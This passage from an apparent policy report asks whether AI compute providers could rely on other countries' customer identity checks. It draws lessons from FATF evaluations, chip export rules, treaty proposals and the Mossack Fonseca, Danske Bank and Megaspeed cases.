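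Evaluations also become outdated because years pass between full reviews. A bank reading a 2019 report learns little about a supervisor that has since lost half its staff. Follow-up reports help, but they tend to focus on the faults the original evaluators found.

A listing can also be hard to interpret. FATF may list a country because it seldom prosecutes people who finance terrorism, even if its banks are good at tracing shareholders. Another country with weak customer checks may stay off the list because it does well at everything else. The parts of an evaluation that are useful for reliance cover customer due diligence, supervision and what banks do in practice. The EU's ban does not account for these differences, so it is simple to apply but sometimes unfair.

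FATF can't control how banks react to a listing. For example, it asks them not to disrupt humanitarian aid and legitimate trade with Burma. But banks often reduce their dealings with listed countries anyway, as Lagarda and Verastegui found after grey-listings.

### A standard for compute

FATF's evaluators compare a country's rules with a written standard for what a bank should know about a customer. Nobody has written an equivalent standard for compute providers, so an evaluator assessing Japan's rules would have nothing to compare them with.

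Equivalence would be difficult to define because governments want different things from the checks: India wants to trace hackers, China wants to stop fraud, and the United States wants to find customers with Chinese parent companies. An Indian provider's file could be as good as an American one for finding a hacker but useless for enforcing the November rule. "Equivalent" has no meaning until countries agree on what the checks are for. Banks in most countries at least share the aim of finding the person behind an account.

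A workable standard would probably begin with the customer's legal identity, its full ownership chart, the headquarters of its ultimate parent and the number of chips it rents. It would also need a common threshold. If Japan required checks on every customer above 12 million TPP and Germany on every customer above 6 million, a German provider could not expect a Japanese provider to have a file on a company renting 600 H100s (about 9.5 million TPP).

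Evaluators would also need to test whether the checks worked. They could read a sample of customer files, as a supervisor does, or send test customers, such as a shell company with a hidden parent in Shanghai that asks several providers for 800 chips. If most of the providers agreed, the country's rules would not be equivalent in practice, whatever its law required.

Somebody would have to decide who evaluates each country's rules. If 30 countries each judged the other 29, they would make 870 judgments, while one body judging all 30 against a single standard would make only 30.

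### Certifying countries instead of companies

In August 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify a country if its laws met international standards for AI and its regulators could enforce them. It would not normally certify individual companies. The co-authors came from universities, research institutes and Microsoft, and they based the design partly on FATF and the UN agencies for shipping and aviation.

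In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets minimum standards, audits each country's aviation authorities and publishes the results, but it cannot ground an aircraft. National governments enforce the standards. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country does not meet them, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China recognises foreign crew licences if the requirements behind them at least match ICAO's minimum, so the Chinese authorities need not compare their own rules for pilots with, say, Brazil's.

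Under the proposal, certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them advanced chips. A country might have to write these bans into law before it could be certified. Governments usually have to persuade one another to punish a violator, but bans already in law would take effect unless governments persuaded one another not to act. Trager and colleagues concede that this stronger version would be harder to launch, and that it could collapse if a few large markets left.

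The import ban would let many countries put pressure on a lax one, instead of leaving this to the United States. But the chip ban looks more practical, because software is much harder to control than physical goods, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge. A customs officer can't see, for example, whether a shoe's designer used an AI model from an uncertified country.

In the version of the standards that they sketch, a country would license three things:

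- the development and deployment of frontier models trained with more than, say, 10<sup>24</sup> operations;
- AI companies that train models above some amount of computation;
- data centres and their operators above a certain size, such as 1,000 data-centre chips.

A licensed data centre could not supply computing power to an unlicensed AI company or for an unlicensed project. It would also have to account for the chips it bought, protect its customers' models against theft, and report customers that trained frontier models or used them for high-risk purposes.

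The German provider would then no longer have to judge whether a developer was trustworthy, because a regulator would have done so when it issued the licence. The provider would mainly need to confirm that the licence was genuine and belonged to the company asking for compute. A licence listed in a public register is also much easier to share with foreign providers than a file of passports.

But the provider would still need to know who required a licence. The drug-design company's 600 H100s, running at their full theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers, would perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 20 days. If the company only simulates proteins, it may never use that many operations to train a model, and the provider would have to take the company's word or monitor how it used the chips. The sketch also doesn't specify how a data centre should trace a customer's owners, and is clearer about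 who should judge countries than about what a good customer check contains.

As evidence that certification works, Trager and colleagues point out that aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO's founders met, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. But better engines, radar and weather forecasts must also have contributed a great deal. The more useful evidence from aviation is that governments that disagree about almost everything else have accepted a common minimum standard for decades.

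Countries without the staff to inspect data centres could ask the organisation to do it, though they would still be responsible for punishing violations. This could matter for a country like Malaysia, where data centres have multiplied quickly. A foreign provider might also trust the organisation's results more than those of a new national agency.

### Customer rules in treaty proposals

More recent proposals for AI treaties pay less attention to customers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals and finds KYC for compute providers in only two. Most of the eight include inspectors inside data centres.

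One of the two, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), would limit large-scale cloud computing to verified and approved users. Providers would establish who each user is, what they intend to do and how much computing power they use. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that voluntary disclosure is inadequate, and so is a law that nobody has the means to oversee. Banking law applies a similar test to a firm whose customer checks a bank relies on.

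The treaty drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would instead let only member countries own chips that might contribute to superintelligence, or do the supervised AI work that the treaty still allowed. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as the only one of the eight that restricts cloud access for countries outside the agreement. A provider would then have to establish which country a customer came from, and careful customer records would not help a provider in a non-member country gain access. Scher and colleagues accept this because they believe that a single violation could kill everyone. If they are right about the danger, excluding some honest customers is a minor harm by comparison.

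Koopmanschap and Barten consider whether enforcement is technically feasible and leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, but their figures show how little an evaluator could verify from outside. The research group Epoch AI has located the data centres that hold about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it has traced far more chips to the companies that own them. Satellites can reliably detect a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones, even some well above the November rule's threshold. Because many of the relevant data centres look like ordinary buildings, an evaluator who wanted to know whether a country supervised all its compute providers would need sales records from chip suppliers.

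### How chip policy already sorts countries

The US government has assessed countries several times when setting compute policy, but it has hardly considered their customer checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out the most elaborate attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. The bureau would have judged applications by the sensitivity of the destination, the amount of computing power and the security terms the recipient accepted.

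In practice this produced three tiers. Companies in 18 allied countries could get chips with few restrictions. Those in Macau and Country Group D:5 could expect a refusal. Most other countries had a cap of 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) for 2025 to 2027, although approved companies could exceed it. Exporters were to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the government announced that it would not enforce the rule.

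Germany was in the top tier and Poland in the middle one. Both countries apply EU anti-money-laundering law, and neither generally required cloud companies to identify customers, so KYC rules do not explain the difference. The bureau wanted large clusters of chips in places with a comparatively low risk of "diversion or misuse", and it noted that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. A thorough ownership check would help expose such subsidiaries, but a country could not have moved up a tier just by requiring one.

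The United Arab Emirates moved in the other direction. It was in the middle tier in January 2025. In May, President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two governments announced a very large AI campus there, to run on American chips. The EU kept the UAE on its list of high-risk countries for money laundering until August. The American decision reflected diplomacy, investment and promises about security, while the European one reflected how well banks and officials kept out dirty money. The German provider cannot learn from either decision whether a data centre in Abu Dhabi checks who rents its chips.

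In the November 2026 rule, the bureau again used diversion risk to choose five countries for extra licence requirements. It also warned governments that tolerate evasion. That warning concerns their conduct, but the bureau has not published criteria that a country could work towards.

| Judgment | What mainly decides a country's place | Would better customer checks improve it? |
|---|---|---|
| FATF's lists | Law and practice against laundering | Yes, but many other faults count too |
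| EU high-risk list | FATF's lists and the Commission's own assessments | Yes, in the same way |
| AI Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | Alliances and the risk of diversion or misuse | Hardly |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Membership | No |
| Certification by Trager and colleagues | Whether the country adopts and enforces the standards | Yes, if the standards include them |

Sorting countries by alliance gives some indication of the risk that a foreign government will seize the chips in its territory or secretly use them, which even the most careful customer checks would not prevent. But alliances are a poor guide to whether a provider in Osaka has traced a drug company's shareholders, and sorting countries this way gives a country like Malaysia little reason to improve its checks. A grey-listed country, by contrast, receives an action plan and knows what it must do to leave the list.

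### Checks from a rival state

China and the United States can cooperate on aviation because neither gains from a crash by a badly trained crew. Their interests may conflict on compute, because the United States wants to keep Chinese military laboratories from getting access to advanced chips and the Chinese government may want to help those laboratories get it.

Trager and colleagues recognise that powerful states' interests diverge more in AI than in aviation or nuclear technology, but they expect those states to share some aims, such as preventing a global catastrophe and keeping small groups from threatening them. A Chinese provider's check might therefore be credible for a private hacker or a fraudster whom Beijing also wants to catch. It would be much less credible if the customer were a front for the Chinese army.

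How far a provider can trust a foreign check depends on what the file contains. If a company applies to the German provider with a file from a Chinese cloud company that names a parent in Shanghai, the provider can safely believe it, because neither the customer nor the Chinese government had any reason to invent the fact. The provider should place little weight on a statement in the file that the customer has no military links. Providers can therefore use a check from a rival state to refuse customers or apply for a licence, even if nobody would use it to approve a customer.

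The German provider can't fully solve the problem by making its own check. Governments control company registers, and a government that wanted to hide a laboratory could issue a genuine certificate for a company that exists only on paper. The provider would see the same certificate whether it searched the register itself or received a copy. Banks face the same risk, but states seldom do this to help an ordinary criminal launder money.

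Even if a violation were discovered, other countries might not know whom to blame. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, ask how to tell whether a cloud provider or its customer was responsible, and whether a government was behind it. They suggest requiring providers and host governments to report violations, since those parties should notice problems on their own territory sooner than an international inspector would. A government that reported several violations a year would earn some trust. If inspectors kept finding violations that a government had failed to report, other countries could stop accepting its providers' files.

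Secrecy is another obstacle. Customer lists show which companies are building large models, and the US government would not want Chinese officials reading them to evaluate American rules. Trager and colleagues would have governments inspect their own most advanced companies, so that the international body saw less sensitive detail. But China would then have to trust American inspectors' reports on American companies. The US would face a difficulty too, because Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval.

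Friendly countries could form a club without their rivals. Trager and colleagues describe such a club as quicker to set up and better at sharing information, though countries outside it would see it as less legitimate. Germany and Japan would be natural members because they have compatible data-protection rules, have been through FATF's evaluations and were in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule. But each would have to adopt its own customer rules for compute providers before it could judge the other's equivalent.

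## How reliance on others' checks has worked in practice

Neither Germany nor Japan has such rules for compute providers yet, so most of the evidence on relying on others' checks comes from finance. That evidence is skewed toward failures, because a bank that relies on an accountant's file and never has a problem doesn't make the news. The two best-documented cases, Mossack Fonseca and Danske Bank, were both serious failures.

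### Mossack Fonseca and its introducers

Mossack Fonseca, a law firm in Panama City, set up shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide who really owns a yacht or a London flat. The firm rarely dealt with the people behind the companies. A bank, lawyer or accountant would order a company for a client, and Mossack Fonseca often relied on this intermediary, known as an introducer, to vouch for the client's identity.

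In April 2016 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and its partners began publishing stories based on the Panama Papers, 11.5 million documents leaked from the law firm Mossack Fonseca. ICIJ's *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Firm’s Chaotic Scramble to Identify Clients* describes a second leak, of documents from 2016 and 2017. Two months after the firm discovered the first breach, it still could not identify the owners of more than 70 percent of its 28,500 active companies in the British Virgin Islands, or of 75 percent of its 10,500 in Panama. That is nearly 28,000 of the 39,000 companies.

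The figures come from the firm's own records, made while its staff were trying hard to find the owners, so they are unlikely to exaggerate the problem. But they cover a single firm, whose customers often came to it for secrecy. They also don't show whether the introducers knew their clients. Many probably did, and Mossack Fonseca spent the following year emailing them for names and documents. Others had lost touch with their clients, including a Swiss adviser who acted for 80 of the companies and wrote in March 2017 that one client had disappeared.

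Mossack Fonseca's lawyer told ICIJ's partners that the firm's clients were the lawyers, bankers and accountants, not the end users, and that it always knew what it was required to know about the owners. In correspondent banking, a New York bank treats a Ghanaian bank as its customer in roughly the same way. But Mossack Fonseca created the shell companies and served them for years, so they seem to have been its customers too. A cloud company has a better case for calling the reseller its customer, because it may have no dealings with the company that ends up using the chips.

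#### What BVI law allowed

Eurolatamlex's *Panama Papers* reports that BVI law at the time let company-formation firms rely on overseas banks, law firms and other intermediaries to identify owners. In practice, the intermediary often did not pass on the owner's name. A firm that followed Recommendation 17 would have had the name in its own records from the first day, even if the intermediary kept the copy of the passport. The case is therefore strong evidence about what happens when firms skip the recommendation's first criterion, but much weaker evidence about firms that meet it.

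According to internal emails, the firm suggested that an accountant in Uruguay handwrite and backdate an ownership document so that the file would appear to have been accurate all along. The accountant refused, reportedly because a handwriting expert would easily expose it. A relying firm that asks for evidence only after a regulator requests it can't be sure that the evidence existed before the request.

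The firm's staff also had doubts about the arrangement. In 2016 the Seychelles regulator asked who owned some of the 5,379 active companies the firm had set up there. A senior director wrote to colleagues that relying on certain third parties was a "gray area" and "could be considered a breach" of Seychelles law. Months later, auditors from the country's financial crime agency concluded that the local office had violated six anti-money-laundering laws and regulations, and that it did not regularly monitor high-risk customers with political connections. Recommendation 17 would have left that monitoring to Mossack Fonseca no matter how good its introducers were.

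The BVI had begun to tighten its rules shortly before the scandal. From January 2016, a firm that relied on an introducer needed a written agreement and had to hold the owners' identity details itself, with extra time to comply for older companies. A 2017 law then required these firms to enter the details of most companies' owners in a secure database that the BVI authorities could search, partly so that they could answer requests from British police within a day. Since January 2025, most companies have had to file their owners' details with the public registrar, though the public cannot freely browse them. Introducers can still help with the checks, but the owners' names must be sent to the BVI.

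#### What the failure cost the firm

In November 2016 the BVI regulator fined Mossack Fonseca's local office $440,000 for breaking anti-money-laundering rules, or about $22 for each BVI company whose owner the firm could not identify. The fine did not correspond exactly to those companies, but no serious ownership check costs as little as $22. If a firm weighs the cost of a check against the likely penalty, Mossack Fonseca would have had little financial reason to find out who the owners were.

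The leak itself did Mossack Fonseca far more damage. Clients moved to other firms, some banks refused to process payments to it, and it closed in 2018. But the firm could hardly have anticipated an anonymous leak of 11.5 million documents when deciding how much to spend on compliance.

Panamanian prosecutors had the two founders arrested in 2017 on money-laundering charges, which both denied. In June 2024 a judge acquitted them and all the other former employees on trial, citing insufficient evidence and problems with how investigators had handled the evidence, according to Akarinohon's *Panama papers*. The case shows that a large firm lacked records it needed, whether or not anyone there committed a crime.

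### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

The head office of Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, trusted its Estonian branch to check customers properly. This was not reliance under Recommendation 17, because the branch was part of the same company and head office was not using the branch's files to open accounts of its own. But the case does test the idea behind the easier terms for corporate groups, that a parent can make sure its own offices carry out the checks.

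The main source is the *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018), which the Danish law firm Bruun & Hjejle wrote for the bank. The firm also advised Danske on other matters, so it did not present its investigation as impartial. It cleared the board, the chairman and the chief executive of breaching their legal obligations to the bank, and readers may want to treat that conclusion with more caution than the rest. The findings about the branch are damning, and a firm working for the bank had no reason to invent them.

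#### What head office believed

Danske acquired the Estonian business in 2007 when it bought a Finnish bank, and turned it into a branch the next year. At any time the branch had 3,000 to 4,000 customers in a portfolio for people and companies from outside Estonia, including many from Russia and other former Soviet states. Head office knew that such customers were high-risk, but for years it believed that the branch's procedures dealt with the risk.

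Danske Bank had few ways to find out whether its Estonian branch was checking customers properly. The branch ran on its own computer system, so the group's monitoring did not cover it. In 2008 Danske dropped a plan to move its Baltic business onto the group's system because the move would have cost too much and taken too many people. Many of the branch's customer documents were also in Estonian or Russian. The group's compliance department sent the board generally reassuring reports, and internal audit's findings were mostly positive from 2011 to 2013.

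There were warnings from the start. In 2007 the Estonian supervisor published a critical inspection report, and Russia's central bank warned, through the Danish supervisor, of possible tax evasion and money laundering worth "billions of rubles monthly". A follow-up inspection in 2009 was less critical. In 2013 the branch reassured head office with the minutes of a meeting with the Estonian supervisor. Bruun & Hjejle found that head office relied too heavily on those minutes, which were less favourable than people in the bank generally made out. It also found that the minutes were based on information from the branch, which means head office was in effect treating the branch's own account as the supervisor's.

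A whistleblower at the branch raised the alarm in late 2013. Internal auditors then examined the branch again. They and an outside consultancy found that it knew too little about its customers, their beneficial owners and where their money came from. Staff screened customers and payments mostly by hand, and did not respond properly to suspicious ones. Even so, within a few months head office seems to have thought the problem was under control. The branch did not close the last of the accounts until early 2016.

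#### The sums involved

The portfolio had about 10,000 customers between 2007 and 2015. They made or received roughly 7.5 million payments, and about €200 billion flowed through their accounts, an average of about €20 million per customer. The branch reported 653 of the customers, about one in fifteen, to the Estonian authorities as suspicious.

The investigation covered the 10,000 customers and some 5,000 other foreign-linked customers. By September 2018 the investigators had examined about 6,200 of them and judged the vast majority suspicious. That is a much higher rate, but it can't be assumed to hold for the 8,800 still waiting, because the investigators had started with the customers who matched the most risk indicators. "Suspicious" meant only that the investigators had found a ground for suspicion and could not rule it out.

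The €200 billion is the total flow of payments, though people often describe it as the amount laundered. Bruun & Hjejle expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious but gave no estimate, because its investigators had reviewed customers rather than individual transactions. Danske Bank says that many of these customers should never have been customers.

#### Supervision was not enough

Suppose a German bank had relied in 2010 on the Estonian branch's file on a Russian-owned company. The branch belonged to a large EU bank and had to carry out CDD under the same EU directive as the German bank. Its supervisor had inspected it twice in three years. On paper, the arrangement would easily have met the conditions on supervision and equivalence, but the German bank could still have received a file that didn't show who owned the company.

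This is the strongest evidence in finance that those two conditions are not a guarantee. They still have some use, since a highly critical report by the Estonian supervisor in December 2014 helped bring about the closure. But a relying firm that had asked for the documents behind a few ownership charts would probably have learned more than one that checked whether the branch was on a register of supervised banks.

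Outside banks also put pressure on the branch. One bank that cleared its dollar payments ended the relationship in 2013 because of laundering concerns, before head office had grasped the problem. The branch began to wind down the portfolio in earnest after the last such bank left in 2015. These correspondents had something to lose, could see the payments and were free to leave, which counts in favour of Recommendation 13, but they had also cleared the branch's dollars for years. Asking a respondent about its procedures is of limited use if the respondent lies. In December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion for misleading American banks about the branch's customers and controls.

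A cloud company that keeps every subsidiary on one account system should do better than Danske did. It would lose that advantage if it bought a data-centre operator in Johor and left the operator's customer database separate to save money. A regulator should watch someone at head office open and read a customer file from the newest subsidiary before it lets a group use the easier terms.

### Interviews, ratings and the missing numbers

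Interviews are a more direct way than scandals to learn how useful reliance is to an ordinary bank. For *The correlation of Financial Action Task Force recommendations*, Sultan, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 compliance officers from financial institutions and their regulators about using third parties and financial technology for CDD. They conclude that Recommendation 17 is restrictive, contradictory, time-consuming and badly lacking in standardisation, and that it hinders opening accounts online or across borders and bringing people without bank accounts into the financial system. They suggest that FATF revisit it together with Recommendation 10, on CDD, and Recommendation 15, on new technologies.

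Twenty-five interviews can show what annoys people about a rule, but not how many banks avoid it or how accurate borrowed files are. Compliance officers also have an interest in rules that are easier to follow. Some of the complaints may mean the rule is working, since it is meant to stop banks from relying on unsupervised technology companies.

The complaint about standardisation deserves more weight, because an accountant and a bank can record different things about the same client even when both are careful. A compute rule could avoid much of this by specifying what a customer file must contain before providers start exchanging files. That would be far easier now, while few providers have built their systems around a legal duty.

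It is hard to establish how often banks use reliance. An EU firm must notify its supervisor before it outsources customer checks, but the articles on reliance contain no such duty, so supervisors don't routinely count how often it happens. The relying bank's customers may not notice it either, apart from not having to show their passports again. Sultan and colleagues say that the literature rarely discusses Recommendation 17 in detail, especially for developing countries.

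FATF's evaluators rate each country's law against Recommendation 17, so a country whose law contains the right conditions can be "compliant" even if no bank there has ever relied on another firm's customer checks. If a country forbids reliance, evaluators can treat the Recommendation as not applicable. FATF's ratings of how well measures work in practice cover preventive measures as a whole, so a poor result could come from weak monitoring or unreported suspicions rather than reliance.

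### Where reliance has caused little trouble

American brokers offer a more encouraging example. A broker often holds accounts for the clients of an investment adviser, who knows them much better than the broker does. The US identification rules of 2003 let a broker rely on another firm only if that firm had to run an anti-money-laundering program, and investment advisers did not have to. In 2004 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said they would not recommend enforcement action against brokers that relied on registered advisers anyway, as long as the arrangement met the other conditions, including a contract and a yearly certification.

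The staff meant this relief to be temporary, but they kept renewing it into the 2020s. At each renewal, they could have ended it if relying on others' checks was causing serious trouble. Their decisions are only indirect evidence that it wasn't, because brokers wanted the relief and ending it would have disrupted many accounts. Still, a regulator seems unlikely to keep extending something for two decades if it doesn't work.

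The example is useful for compute because the advisers' position was rather like that of a cloud company in Singapore. A supervisor examined them for other purposes, but they had no general legal duty to carry out these checks, so they took on the duty by contract. However, the SEC could already inspect an adviser's books and had jurisdiction over both firms. A contract between a German provider and a Japanese one would not give a German regulator that kind of access.

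Lawmakers have also kept reliance after the scandals. The EU retained it in its 2024 regulation, and American regulators proposed this June to allow it for stablecoin issuers. EU legislators had both Mossack Fonseca and Danske to learn from, and they seem to have concluded that the conditions for reliance needed tightening, as the BVI did, rather than that every bank should check every customer from scratch.

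### Megaspeed

The compute industry has no equivalent of the Danske report. Its best-known dispute over who is behind a foreign provider concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. The case is still open, and many of the claims about it are unproven.

#### Who controls the company

In October 2025, Cheong and Lim (2025) tried to trace the Singaporean businessman behind Megaspeed for *THE MEGASPEED MYSTERY*, a report in *The Straits Times*. The address of an investment company he owned was a co-working space, where the receptionist had no record of the company. That month, US Senator Tom Cotton called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government, and asked the Commerce Department in a letter to investigate (Senator Tom Cotton's office, *Cotton to Lutnick*, 2025). Thairath Online, citing Bloomberg,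 reports that Megaspeed imported Nvidia equipment worth many thousands of times its cash on hand without explaining where the money came from.

Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), citing earlier reporting, puts Megaspeed's purchases at more than $4.8 billion over two years. If half the money went on other equipment and each chip cost $30,000, the rest would buy 80,000 chips, about a hundred times as many as a Chinese company can rent before the November rule requires a licence.

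*Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang* (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's chief executive at the time was also a key controller of the company, and that the police assessed that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to downplay her role. The police gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. In February 2026, they also concluded that there was not enough evidence that she had committed any offence over the suspected false declarations about servers.

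#### Where the servers went

Singapore police are investigating whether servers that companies bought and sent through Singapore to Malaysia then went somewhere else, contrary to what the companies had declared. US officials suspect that chips reached China.

On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule, which refers to a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies are or will become involved in diversion. The rule does not state that a diversion took place. Suppliers now need a licence to send the seven companies anything that US export law covers, and Commerce will normally refuse it.

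One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, although the rule does not name Apex's parent. Alibaba responded that Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

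| Question | Allegation or suspicion | What authorities had published by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Chinese state own or control Megaspeed? | A US senator called it a spin-off of a Chinese state-owned company | No finding; the Entity List gives "7Road International" as another name for two of the companies |
| Did the then chief executive hide her role? | Singapore police suspected it | Police assessed that she knowingly downplayed it |
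| Did Megaspeed divert chips to China? | US officials suspect it | A "significant risk", not a finding that it happened |
| Did companies make false declarations in Singapore? | Police are investigating Megaspeed and six people | Not enough evidence against the former chief executive; the rest is open |
| Did Megaspeed break US export law? | The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation | No reported charges |

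The absence of charges may only mean that Singapore and the US need more time, since both have prosecuted other people over chips. Singapore charged four people and four companies between February 2025 and July 2026, and the US government counts 17 people charged in six investigations. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said after the blacklisting that Singapore's investigation would continue.

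#### Which condition would have applied

If a German provider had wanted to rely on Megaspeed's file on a Chinese customer, the third criterion of Recommendation 17 would have ruled this out, because Singapore does not supervise cloud companies for CDD. The provider could have established this without opening the file or finding out who owned Megaspeed. The case also shows that two friendly governments can have rules that are far from equivalent. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expects companies to take them into account and will act against fraud.

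But the main allegations concern Megaspeed as a customer. A company that sold it servers had to find out who controlled it and where the servers would go. Recommendation 17 could have helped only if a supervised firm, such as Megaspeed's bank, had already traced the owners. Otherwise the supplier would have had to trace them itself. In either case, the supplier would have had to keep monitoring after the sale, because another firm's earlier checks don't cover that.

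The police had trouble getting records too. They could not rely on the companies' declarations, so they sought information from the countries the servers came from and might have ended up in. By Singapore's account, the American server maker Supermicro gave them limited cooperation. The police have been asking US authorities for help with the company since July 2025 and have received little. Singapore also says it first learned of the US interest in Megaspeed when American officials inspected the company in June 2025, four months after Singapore began its own investigation and at least six months after Commerce opened one.

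Bank supervisors in different countries usually have standing agreements for such requests. Even with an agreement, Singapore might struggle to hold anyone to account, because the former chief executive did not live there and none of the six people still under investigation has been in the country since the inquiry started.
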